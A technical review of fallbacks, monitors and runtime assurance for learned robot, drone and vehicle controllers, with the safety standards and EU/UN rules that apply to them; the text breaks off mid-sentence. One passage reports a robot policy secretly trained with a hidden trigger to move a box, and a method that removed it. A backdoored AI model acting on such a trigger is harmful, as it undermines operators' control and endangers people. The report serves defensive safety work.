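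The model took about 30 seconds to answer in the trial because the team had chosen a slower one that recognised diver flags well. The system is designed for a boat that starts at rest, but a ship moving at 5 metres per second would travel 150 metres in 30 seconds, and the image the model used would be badly out of date. Christensen and colleagues recommend using a model that answers in less than ten seconds and querying it repeatedly as the situation changes.

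Ships that use such a fallback don't have to follow the MASS Code yet. The code has been in effect since 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary and applies only to cargo ships (Cyprus Mail, *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code*, 2026). The master, who may be ashore, keeps overall responsibility. The IMO has put off the question of passenger ships (Morgan, *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, 2026), so the code would not yet cover a commercial ferry based on milliAmpère, which began as a prototype. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032 (MarineLink, *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*). Christensen and colleagues worked from the draft code, so a designer who wants to use their approach has to check it against the adopted text.

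### Reaching a place and choosing the right one

AESOP's 100% success rate measures whether the drone reached the region the model selected, not whether that region was a good choice. If the model selected a burning roof from its list of regions, the drone would land there on time, the theorem would still hold, and the flight would count as a success.

A fallback needs two kinds of safety. Dynamic safety means that the vehicle can reach a place in time, within its physical limits, and stay there. Engineers can prove this from a model of how the vehicle moves. Semantic safety means that the place and the route are safe given what is there. Engineers have only test results for this, and those may not carry over to new situations. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the correctness of the model's selections needs further analysis. Engineers also have only test results for robot policies that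 learn to stop on their own.

Overall safety depends heavily on semantic safety, as a rough calculation shows. In a driving simulation, AESOP's detector caught 95% of hazardous anomalies with the larger embedding model and 69% with the smaller one. If the slow model then classified 89% of those as hazards, as GPT-4 did in the air taxi test, the system would respond to about 85% or 61% of hazards. In the rest, the vehicle would carry on, and better planning could not prevent that. These figures come from different tests, and multiplying them assumes that the errors are independent. They may also be too favourable, because the researchers had corrected the object lists in the driving simulation. With the uncorrected lists, the larger model's average accuracy was only 70%.

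Restricting the model to options that engineers have approved limits the damage it can do, but the approval covers only what they checked. In the ship study, every numbered path lay on open water, but some could have led over a diver. Engineers can add fixed rules for known hazards, such as a ban on landing wherever a thermal camera measures more than 60 °C. Such a rule works whatever the model selects, as long as the camera works.

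The riskiest output of AESOP's slow model is that the drone may continue, because if that output is wrong, the drone flies back towards the hazard. Without this option, the drone would have to land after every alarm and wait for a person to clear it to fly, and it would rarely complete a delivery. In most of the tests, Sinha and colleagues set the detector so that about 5% of normal observations would trigger it. At ten observations a second, that would be a false alarm every two seconds on average if they occurred independently. In practice they would cluster because successive images are similar, but they would still interrupt most deliveries.

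## Robot policies trained to stop or back out

In the previous section, a learned model picked a destination or a path, and ordinary control software worked out the movements. A vision-language-action model does both, turning camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into commands for a robot's arm and gripper. No separate planner makes sure the robot always has a safe way out. If the task becomes dangerous halfway through, either the model has to produce the fallback or something outside it has to step in, and researchers have tried both approaches.

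### Movements in batches

In most of the tests below, the robot arm needs a command every 50 milliseconds. Vision-language-action models are often slower than that. π0.5, a widely used one, took 221 milliseconds per answer on a consumer graphics card, according to *When Delay Meets Drift* (Liu and Thapa Magar, 2026). Such a model therefore outputs a batch of movements at a time, called an action chunk, and the robot carries out part of each chunk before switching to the next.

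Every movement in a batch is based on images taken before the model started computing. If somebody moves the plate a moment later, the robot keeps reaching for the old spot until a newer batch arrives. How old its information gets depends on what the robot does while it waits for that batch. *VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements. The table applies the paper's formulas to a robot that makes 20 movements a second and, in the first two arrangements, carries out five movements from each batch.

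| While the model computes, the robot | Average age of a command with a 50 ms delay | With a 200 ms delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 150 ms | 300 ms |
| Finishes the old batch, having requested the new one as late as possible | 150 ms | 300 ms |
| Keeps moving and requests new batches without a break | 50 ms | 275 ms |

A fallback has to allow for the age of the oldest command, not the average age. In one of Liu and Thapa Magar's set-ups, the robot takes a new image every 0.5 seconds and the model needs 0.4 seconds to answer. If a person steps in just after an image, the first command that could take them into account comes 0.9 seconds later. Somebody walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.44 metres in that time. Batching therefore uses up part of the time budget even when the model responds perfectly.

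Common tests of these models hide the problem because the objects stay still and the simulation pauses while the model computes. Wen and colleagues made the objects move and added delays of up to 250 milliseconds. π0.5 set a bowl on a plate moving at 10 centimetres per second in 71.5% of attempts with no delay, but in only 40.5% with a delay of 100 milliseconds. Its success at picking up a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5% to 74%.

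The difference comes partly from how precise the robot has to be. The bowl has to land within about 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, and the plate moves 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds. In other tasks, pauses do more harm than old images. When π0.5 had to drop a package into a moving basket with a 200-millisecond delay, it succeeded in 48.5% of attempts if the robot stood still while waiting and 81.5% if it kept moving. Moving while waiting raised the success rate of GR00T N1.7, a model from NVIDIA, by only two percentage points. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a delay acceptable for one model or task is acceptable for another.

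### When the camera has moved as well

Engineers often test how a robot reacts to delay separately from how it reacts to an unfamiliar scene. Liu and Thapa Magar tested both together, with π0.5 placing bowls on plates in simulation. They rotated the main camera around the table by up to 60 degrees from its training viewpoint and added delays of up to 400 milliseconds. They ran each of the 20 combinations from the same 200 starting situations, for a total of 4,000 episodes. They counted an episode as unsafe if the robot pushed an uninvolved object more than 2 centimetres or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 newtons, roughly the weight of 15 kilograms.

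| Camera rotation | Unsafe episodes without delay | Unsafe episodes with 400 ms delay | Success without delay | Success with 400 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 8% | 97% | 91.5% |
| 30° | 7.5% | 17.5% | 89% | 45% |
| 45° | 6% | 35.5% | 76% | 22.5% |
| 60° | 21.5% | 58.5% | 57.5% | 6% |

From the training viewpoint, the delay added 3.5 percentage points to the rate of unsafe episodes. The same increase at 60 degrees would have produced a rate of 25%, but the actual rate was 58.5%, which is 33.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 25 to 43). With a delay of 200 milliseconds, close to the time π0.5 itself takes on the consumer card, the excess was already 16.5 points.

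Two errors that are tolerable separately can be dangerous together. Suppose the gripper should pass a glass with 3 centimetres to spare, but a rotated camera causes an error of 2 centimetres and old commands cause another 2. The gripper would miss the glass with either error alone but knock it over with both. In one of the simulated episodes, the robot completed its task safely with only a delay or only a rotated camera. With both, it swept across the table, knocked a second bowl 19 centimetres and pressed on the table with 201 newtons.

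A monitor that recognised such episodes early would help. It might do this by measuring how much two successive batches differ on the movements they both cover. On average, this difference grew as the camera moved further from its usual place. Within a single viewpoint, however, it did not predict which episodes the delay would make unsafe, so it would be a poor trigger for a fallback by itself.

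The evidence comes from one model and one group of simulated tasks, with a constant delay in each test. Real delays vary, and an occasional long one could be worse. The result is still a reason to test a robot with its slowest expected response and its worst expected camera position at the same time.

### Teaching a model to hold still

A factory may want a robot to keep most of its skills but never perform a particular task. Researchers have adapted several methods for making models "unlearn" a skill, and they usually check whether the robot still completes the task when it starts from the beginning. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the task is already under way.

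They let the original model, OpenVLA-OFT, begin a forbidden task in simulation and then handed control to a version trained not to do it. One handover came ten commands after the robot first started to close its gripper, and the other came halfway between that point and the end of the task. The table gives averages over three groups of tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. Incidents are mostly dropped or fallen objects.

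| Training method | Forbidden task finished from the beginning | Finished after handover | Incidents after handover | Success at other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 98% | 99.7% | 12.1% | 96% |
| Gradient ascent (penalises correct movements) | 1% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0% |
| NPO-RT (treats the task as a bad example) | 1% | 31.9% | 19.9% | 96% |
| Refusal FT (returns the arm to its home position) | 0.2% | 11.6% | 4.1% | 88% |
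| SAFI | 0% | 1.3% | 0% | 95% |

NPO-RT looks excellent in tests that start from the beginning, but after a handover the robot finished nearly a third of the forbidden tasks. Refusal FT never switched on a stove when it started from the beginning, but did so every time it took over halfway. The robot can also do harm without finishing the task. When Refusal FT took over halfway through placing a wine bottle on a rack, it never completed the placement, but 65% of its runs had an incident. By contrast, most of the original model's incidents occurred in runs that ended with the item correctly in the basket.

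SAFI, a method proposed by Liu and colleagues, trains the model to hold the robot's arm still instead of performing a forbidden task. At every point in recordings of that task, they replace the arm movement with a command to stay still, while the gripper keeps doing what it was doing at that moment, such as holding a bottle. They then train the model on these edited recordings together with unchanged recordings of permitted tasks. Training took about 12 minutes per forbidden task on powerful hardware and left the model's speed practically unchanged, at about 58 milliseconds per batch.

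The robot needs to be taught the response throughout the recording. When Liu and colleagues taught the response using only moments from before the gripper closed, the robot still refused to start the task, but after a handover it finished the task in 99% to 100% of runs. Training also needs recordings of permitted tasks, because without them the robot failed every other task too. With both, success at other tasks fell only from about 96% to 95%.

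SAFI also worked against sabotage. Liu and colleagues tested SAFI on a model that someone had secretly trained to move a certain box to a chosen place whenever the box appeared. The model moved the box there in 87.5% of runs before SAFI and in none afterwards.

SAFI does not reliably meet the requirement that a fallback end in a state the machine can hold. In one task, the robot had to move a bowl that stood between a plate and a small dish. When SAFI took over halfway through the move, the robot still finished the task in 27.5% of runs. When SAFI ran for twice as long, the robot finished the task in 37.5% of runs, and the gripper was still touching the bowl in only 32.5%. The robot was trained to stay still, but small movements added up. A simple program that commanded the arm to stay still kept hold of the bowl every time.

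Holding still also has to be the right response. Before training, Liu and colleagues checked each task with the simple holding program and kept only those in which holding still kept the robot from either finishing the task or causing an incident. The 1.3% applies to 11 such tasks. A robot pouring boiling water needs to tilt the kettle back instead, and one whose tool is pressing on somebody's hand needs to withdraw. Liu and colleagues suggest teaching other responses, such as putting an object down, but have not yet done so. They tested a single model, in simulation only. Each handover also began with a fresh batch of movements, so the tests leave out any earlier movements that a real robot might still have to carry out.

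### Moving back to a safe position

Robots can also get stuck or drop things during permitted tasks. For these cases, *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the vision-language-action model unchanged and adds two smaller learned components.

SafeLoop's first component uses the last three camera images, the robot's joint positions and its next movement to estimate how likely a hazard is and how soon it would occur. It makes separate estimates for the robot (such as a collision or a jammed arm) and for objects (such as a dropped cup). The second component uses these estimates about once a second to decide whether to carry on, store the current arm position as a safe waypoint, or move back to a stored one. To move back, SafeLoop picks the waypoint with the lowest predicted risk and plans a path that avoids collisions. After moving back, it queries the main model again. Many such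 models' output is partly random, so the next attempt may be different and safer.

Lou and colleagues ran each method 384 times on 24 simulated tasks. These are the results with π0, an older relative of π0.5:

| Method | Success | Runs with a robot hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New movements from the same position | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
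| Moving back according to fixed thresholds | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% |
| SAFE, an existing failure detector, with backtracking | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

SafeLoop cut object hazards and robot hazards by about three quarters each without lowering the success rate. Trying again from the same position helped much less, because an arm wedged behind an object often stays wedged. SafeLoop did only slightly better than SAFE, with about six more successes and 12 fewer runs with an object hazard, but about three more runs with a robot hazard. In 25 runs of each of three tasks on real robot arms, SafeLoop reduced hazards by about 78% on average and succeeded about as often as the model alone.

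Lou and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate, but one of their experiments suggests that false alarms are common. When the robot stopped whenever the predictor detected a risk, it almost never finished a task. π0 alone succeeded in 59.4% of runs, and at most 51% of its runs contained any hazard, so at least 8% were both successful and free of hazards. The predictor apparently raised an alarm in nearly all of those runs. If the robot moves back instead of stopping, a false alarm delays it by a few seconds and it then carries on with the task.

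SafeLoop also does not state how long its predictor takes to compute. The interval between decisions alone can delay the response by a second. In that time, a hand moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 20 centimetres, and a person walks 1.6 metres. SafeLoop is suited to failures that develop slowly, such as a worsening grip, but not to a person walking towards the arm.

Moving back can itself be dangerous. A stored waypoint contains the arm's position and the risk predicted at the time, but the space may no longer be free. For example, someone may have since reached into the area behind the arm. The planned path avoids obstacles only if the robot knows where they are now. If the gripper is holding a cup that has caught on a drawer, pulling back may break the cup or tip over the cabinet. If a joint sensor has failed, any movement is risky. SafeLoop rejects a move if it finds no valid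 path, but then it needs another fallback.

Moving back also cannot undo changes to the scene. A dropped glass stays broken after the arm returns, and the main model may repeat the same mistake. Lou and colleagues therefore limit how often the robot may move back.

### Limits written in words

A hand-written limit, such as "stay 10 centimetres away from the box", is easy to check if a sensor measures the box's position. But if the next customer wants to protect a vase instead, somebody has to change the software. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a filter trained to take the limit as a sentence, such as "avoid the wine bottle".

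The filter uses a learned approximation of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the method from the section on backup manoeuvres that finds every state from which a system can stay safe. A neural network uses the camera images and the sentence to score each command the main controller proposes. If the score is too low, the filter generates 100 or 200 alternatives and, from those that score well enough, picks the one closest to the original command. If none scores well enough, it uses its own best estimate of a safe command.

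The results are modest. The table shows how the filter performed over 50 scenes per task when it relied on camera images and when the simulator supplied exact object positions:

| Task | Collisions without filter | With filter, from images | With filter, from exact positions | Success without filter | With filter, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block past objects | 76% | 46% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
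| Wiping a table around objects | 84% | 72% | 48% | 62% | 6% |

In the first task, the filter had as many collisions when given exact positions as when given images, so misreading the images cannot fully explain them. The filter did follow the sentence to some extent. In a separate test, the robot touched the object it was supposed to avoid in 26% of runs and an object the sentence did not mention in 74%. With objects that had not appeared in the filter's training, it touched the one it was supposed to avoid in 52% of runs. A hand-written distance limit would be the better choice where engineers know the objects in advance and can measure their positions.

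Training such a filter requires examples of violations, and Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models could label them. The most accurate of the 11 models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56% of the violations in still images, so the team used distances from the simulator for training instead.

The filter also has to be fast. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) warns that a safety check can delay a correct decision until it is useless. At 20 commands a second, the filter has 50 milliseconds to process the images, score the command and, if necessary, find another. It processes the images with the part of π0.5 that interprets images and text. A full answer from π0.5 took 221 milliseconds on the consumer card, so this part would have to run in less than a quarter of that time on the same card for the filter to check every command against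 a fresh image. Checking a distance limit takes almost no computing time once the sensor reading arrives.

### What an independent stop adds

SAFI's trained stop failed 1.3% of the time when the model was working normally. The simulation waited for each of the model's answers, and the camera was in the same position as in training. Liu and Thapa Magar's results show that tests under such conditions can be misleading about how well a model performs its task, and nobody has yet tested SAFI's stop with a delay and a rotated camera together.

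A fallback should be independent of the system it backs up, but a stop that comes from the same model also isn't, since a crashed computer or a knocked camera can affect both the task and the stop. Suppose a robot needs to stop 1,000 times. In 900 cases the model is working properly, and its trained stop fails 1.3% of the time, or about 12 times. In the other 100, the robot needs to stop because the model has crashed or its camera has slipped, and the trained stop fails every time. That makes about 112 failures, compared with the 13 expected from the test result. Adding an independent stop that fails 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, would reduce the 112 to about one.

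The learned add-ons are only partly independent. SafeLoop's predictor uses a different model from the one it monitors, but both need working cameras, and after moving back the robot depends on the main model again. Tabbara and colleagues' filter shares its image processing with π0.5, so if it guarded a robot controlled by π0.5, both could fail to detect the same glass. Their experiments did not test this because simple hand-written programs controlled the robot.

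Liu and colleagues' holding program, a simpler stop, never finished a forbidden task, but tasks were included only if it didn't finish them. It kept objects closer to where they were than SAFI did. In the handover tests, the researchers decided when SAFI took over. On a real robot, a monitor would have to trigger the switch, and it could start the holding program instead. The trained stop is more useful when no monitor reacts, for instance because someone has simply told the robot to do something forbidden.

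An independent stop has its own sensor, processor and access to the motors, so it can stop the arm when a person crosses a line on the floor, however long the model takes to answer. It can't recognise that a bottle contains acid. Engineers still have to choose a stop category that keeps the gripper closed. They also have to make the stop delete all movements waiting in the current batch. Otherwise, the robot could resume with commands for a scene that has since changed.

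## What standards and laws require

Under the main safety standards, engineers rate the harm an independent stop has to prevent before they design it. That rating determines how often the stop may fail, so a stop that fails 1% of the time may be good enough for one robot and far too unreliable for another.

### Setting the required reliability

For machinery, ISO 13849-1 (2023) offers a decision tree for choosing a performance level (PL) from a to e, where e is the strictest. The level depends on whether the injury would be slight or permanent, whether people are near the danger rarely or often, and whether they can still get out of the way once the danger arises.

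The warehouse robot can cause permanent injuries, and people use its aisle all day. If it drives slowly enough for them to step aside, the tree leads to PL d. Otherwise, it leads to PL e. Driving slowly therefore lowers the reliability the robot's brakes must have, in addition to giving it more time to brake. The tree is only an example of a method, and standards for particular kinds of machine can prescribe a level directly.

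Carmakers rate severity, exposure and controllability under ISO 26262, which has its own scale. Controllability is the chance that the driver or somebody else can still prevent the harm. A robotaxi has no driver who could prevent it, so its safety requirements tend to be stricter.

Process engineers usually start from the accident rate they are willing to accept. Suppose the company that runs the overheating reactor accepts one burst vessel in a million years. With the failure rates assumed earlier for the cooling, the operator and the relief valve, the vessel would burst once in 10,000 years without the safety system. The safety system has to make bursts 100 times rarer, so it may fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed.

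IEC 61508, the general standard that the process-industry and car standards build on, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table lists them alongside the performance levels for machinery. A dangerous failure is one that would prevent the safety function from working when needed.

| SIL | PL | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in | Failures per use, if rarely needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
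| – | a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years | – |
| 1 | b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 1 | c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | – | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

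The last column comes only from IEC 61508 and applies to functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, such as the reactor's shutdown. The shutdown's limit of one failure in a hundred demands is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

These levels apply to one safety function on one machine. If a company runs 1,000 warehouse robots for 5,000 hours a year each, and their stops only just meet PL d, it should expect up to five dangerous failures a year. A failure can injure someone only if a person is in the robot's way before its self-tests or a technician finds the fault. An operator with a large fleet needs to do this calculation, because the level alone doesn't show how many failures to expect across the fleet.

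IEC 61508 sets separate requirements for the probability of hardware failure, redundancy and the rigour of development. The weakest result among the three determines the safety integrity level (SIL), so a low failure rate alone is not enough to reach a given level. The standard regulates development because software errors are present from the start rather than caused by wear, and a failure rate calculated from the age of components does not account for them.

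### One fault must not disable both

Two safety channels that each fail once in 1,000 uses will both fail only once in a million uses if their failures are independent. If 10% of the failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as a flooded cabinet, they will fail together about once in 10,000 uses. Components that are ten times as reliable would reduce this to once in 100,000 uses, which is still ten times as often as the original channels would fail together if their failures were independent.

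Standards regulate what redundant channels may share. ISO 13849-1 scores designs out of 100 for measures against common-cause failures, such as separating cables and using different technologies, and a design with redundant channels must score at least 65. Under the standard's category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, and under category 4 the function must also survive a build-up of undetected faults.

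The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, set one default for a robot's safety functions, PL d with a category 3 design. The current edition, from 2025, sets requirements for individual safety functions and is less strict for small, slow, low-force robots. For most industrial arms, PL d remains the usual level for functions that protect people.

A robot arm that stops when somebody approaches could meet these requirements by using a laser scanner to scan the floor, so the stop still works when dirt covers the learned model's camera. Two processors check each other's results, and each can cut the motors' power through its own relay. The stop's software runs where the learned model can neither overwrite its memory nor use up its computing time. The stop can share the arm's power supply, because spring-loaded brakes clamp shut when the power fails. A drone's fallback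 needs its own power source because it has to keep the drone in the air.

If the learned model and the stop run on one computer, IEC 61508 requires all the software on it to meet the stop's safety integrity level unless engineers can show that the rest cannot interfere with the stop. Without such proof, a neural network would have to meet the same level, which its developers have little hope of achieving.

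IEC 61508 also limits how much a designer may rely on the main controller. If the controller wasn't developed to a safety level, the designer must assume at least one dangerous failure every 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however good its record is. At that rate, with an independent fallback that fails once in 1,000 uses, harm would occur about once in 100 million hours. A learned controller may need the fallback much more often than once in 100,000 hours. If it needs the fallback every hour, almost any dangerous failure of the fallback will lead to harm within the hour, so the designer has to use the hourly rates in the table instead of the fallback's failure rate per use.

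### Untrusted functions in aircraft

Aviation has an additional problem with learned components. Under DO-178C, the standard for software on aircraft, developers must show that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. They trace each part of the code to a requirement and check that their tests have run all of the code. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a presentation from the aerospace company Collins Aerospace, explains why these methods don't work for a neural network. Nothing in the network's code can be traced to a requirement. A test with a single camera image may also run nearly all of the code without showing how the network would handle the next image.

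ASTM F3269 lets developers use a function they cannot fully verify, which the standard calls a complex function, under runtime assurance. The first edition, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition covers aircraft more generally. According to Cofer, the goal was a standard rigorous enough that the US aviation regulator would let developers change the complex function without having the aircraft certified again. Each aircraft still needs the regulator's approval.

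Collins Aerospace demonstrated the idea with an aircraft that steered itself along a taxiway. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line. Three conventional monitors estimated the same distance from satellite positioning, from edges and patterns in the images, and from measured acceleration. The system used whichever monitor's estimate was least uncertain. If the aircraft was straying too far, or the estimates were too uncertain, the system slowed or stopped the aircraft. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway.

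The team trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon to provoke errors. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't provide a failure rate. Cofer also asks whether monitors and backups can always be easier to verify than the network they guard. They can on a taxiway, where satellite positioning and a map are enough to locate the centre line, but no sensor that simple can determine whether a roof is safe for a drone to land on.

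### A reasoned safety case

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires developers to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe, with evidence for every claim. It does not prescribe a failure rate or a set of tests. Developers must address each item in the standard's long lists of hazards and common mistakes, or explain why it does not apply. An independent assessor then checks the argument. Philip Koopman, who called for stricter permits for large robotaxi fleets, led the work on the first draft.

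Cofer's team built an argument of this kind for the taxiing aircraft. Its main claim was that the neural network could not make the aircraft violate its safety requirements. Supporting claims covered the runtime assurance design, the variety of monitors and how the system chose between them. The team generated the software that makes this choice, and a proof that the software is correct, from a formal specification. A critic can challenge any of these claims separately, for instance by asking what happens if fog hides the centre line while the satellite signal is down.

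A safety case can cover questions that a failure rate leaves out. A developer who claims that a stopped robotaxi is safe has to say what happens if it stops in a fast lane, or if a hundred stop at once. The weakness of a safety case is that it is written by people who already believe in the product. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise, and that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

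### Learned components in safety functions

In 2024, international standards bodies published a first technical report linking functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It covers three uses. AI can carry out a safety function, for example when a neural network decides whether an arm must stop. A conventional safety function can guard equipment that AI controls, as in Simplex. Engineers can also use AI to design a safety function.

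TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet the existing safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but other known methods can make up for this. For class III, no known methods are sufficient. A small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might belong to class I. A vision-language-action model with billions of parameters would most likely belong to class III.

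A technical report only informs, so a manufacturer cannot comply with it as it would with a standard. The follow-on, TS 22440, is a technical specification, which can contain requirements. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the second of TS 22440's three parts gives guidance on the same uses of AI and considers how security threats can affect safety. The third part contains worked examples. It was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

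ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It supplements ISO 26262 with a development process for AI components, including requirements for training data and an argument that the component is safe enough. Like TR 5469, it has no formula for converting a neural network's test results into a safety level.

In late 2026, a manufacturer has no generally accepted method for certifying a learned fallback on its own at any SIL or PL. A certification body can still assess and approve a particular component, but that approval depends on the body's own judgement. Manufacturers can use established methods to certify conventional protection around the learned component, which for a typical industrial arm means an independent PL d stop. The learned model may still choose a better response while there is time, but the failure calculation does not count any risk reduction from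 it.

Good test results alone do not change this. SAFI's trained stop failed 1.3% of the time in simulation, which would fall within the SIL 1 band for rarely needed functions, but SIL 1 also has requirements for hardware and development. FORTRESS missed 18% of dangerous scenes on the legged robot, which would be too many even for SIL 1.

Conventional protection helps most where one response is safe in nearly every situation, such as stopping a robot arm. When a drone must choose a roof to land on, the choice itself can be certified only if it is limited to places that people have checked and keep clear.

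### Machinery and AI law in the European Union

EU product laws set broad safety requirements and leave most details to standards. If a manufacturer follows a standard that the European Commission has officially listed for a law, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer can use other solutions but must show in its technical file that they are safe.

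The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. IBF Solutions documents the official correction of that date from 14 January. Software can be a safety component in its own right under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2023). Manufacturers must keep their technical documentation for at least ten years, and authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check safety.

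The regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of product. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, one category is safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A learned stop function that keeps adapting in the factory clearly belongs in this category. It is less clear whether a network that its developers train once and then freeze does too. The regulation's recitals, in which the European Union explains its intentions, exempt software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. A frozen network meets the first condition, but it may not meet the second because its behaviour came from training.

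Official guidance could settle whether a frozen network needs an outside assessment. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission released four chapters in November 2026, including one on cybersecurity and the reliability of control systems. The draft on AI in safety functions still lacked full approval in October. Even the finished guide will not be legally binding, so a cautious manufacturer would plan for an outside assessment of a frozen network too.

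Changing the software later can shift legal responsibility. Suppose a warehouse installs a new model that makes its robots drive faster than their manufacturer planned, and the robots now need extra scanners connected to a modified safety controller. This could count as a substantial modification, which would give the warehouse the duties of a manufacturer. That is much less likely if the new model stays within limits that the existing safety controller enforces.

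The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, including duties on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. These were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as safety components in electricity and water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

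The same regulation stops these duties from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For up to 18 months after January 2027, the maker of a learned safety component for a robot may therefore need an outside assessment before the detailed AI requirements exist. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards listed under the AI Act once these are available.

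The European Union also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A learned fallback fulfils such a function, but a model that only saves energy in a cooling plant does not. The manufacturer cannot avoid the duties just by calling a model a performance feature, because the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people. A reliable conventional fallback makes it easier to argue that a failure of the model would not endanger people.

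### United Nations rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations approved the first international rules on fully driverless cars (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but they are not yet in force. A United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gave the participating countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the rules will be adopted as Regulation No. 185 at the end of January 2027 and take effect the same day.

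The regulation relies on a safety case and an audited safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It relies more on safety cases and on-road monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. This approach is closer to UL 4600 than to the table of failure rates.

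The January draft regulation requires an automated driving system to pose no unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This benchmark can cover situations that nobody listed, but it is hard to measure. For example, a careful driver who had just hit a pedestrian would stay put and look under the car, so a manufacturer would have to show that its robotaxi does something equally safe.

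The drafters also worked on the fallback rules until shortly before the vote. A May proposal, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". The newer term is weaker, so it fits a car that has stopped in its lane because it could not reach the shoulder.

Regulation No. 185 will not apply directly to robotaxis in San Francisco or Wuhan, because neither the United States nor China belongs to the 1958 agreement under which it was drawn up. The forum approved a parallel text for members of a separate 1998 agreement, which includes both countries, but that text takes effect only through national law.

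## The evidence that a fallback works

A safety case for the warehouse robot would be an argument that the robot does not injure people in its aisle when its neural network fails. To judge this argument, an assessor can ask for evidence of each of the five guarantees from the first section and check the assumptions behind that evidence.

| The fallback must | Evidence | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
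| be available from the current state | Proof that the robot always keeps enough distance to brake, and measured stopping distances | Floors, loads and walking speeds stay within the tested range |
| finish in time | Analysis of the monitor's longest run time, and tests with added delays | No other program can slow the monitor, and the brakes respond as fast as in the tests |
| do no harm on the way | Emergency stops with the tallest and heaviest permitted loads | Workers load the shelves as instructed |
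| end in a state that lasts | Overnight test on the steepest ramp with the battery removed | Technicians replace worn brakes |
| work despite the failure | Tests that crash the network, blind the camera and cut the power | The tests include the faults that will occur |

The guarantees affect one another. Braking at 2 metres per second squared can tip a shelf with a base 0.6 metres deep if its centre of gravity is more than about 1.5 metres above the floor. Brakes twice as strong would halve the stopping distance, but they would also halve the height of the centre of gravity at which the shelf can tip. An engineer who fits stronger brakes therefore has to repeat the tipping tests.

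Strong evidence for one guarantee does not make up for weak evidence for another. If one emergency stop in 50 tips the load onto somebody, reducing late stops from one in 10,000 to one in a million hardly changes the total risk.

### What a proof of switching covers

At NASA's Langley Research Center, Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to examine Simplex-style switching in drones. They proved that the whole system stays safe if three conditions hold:

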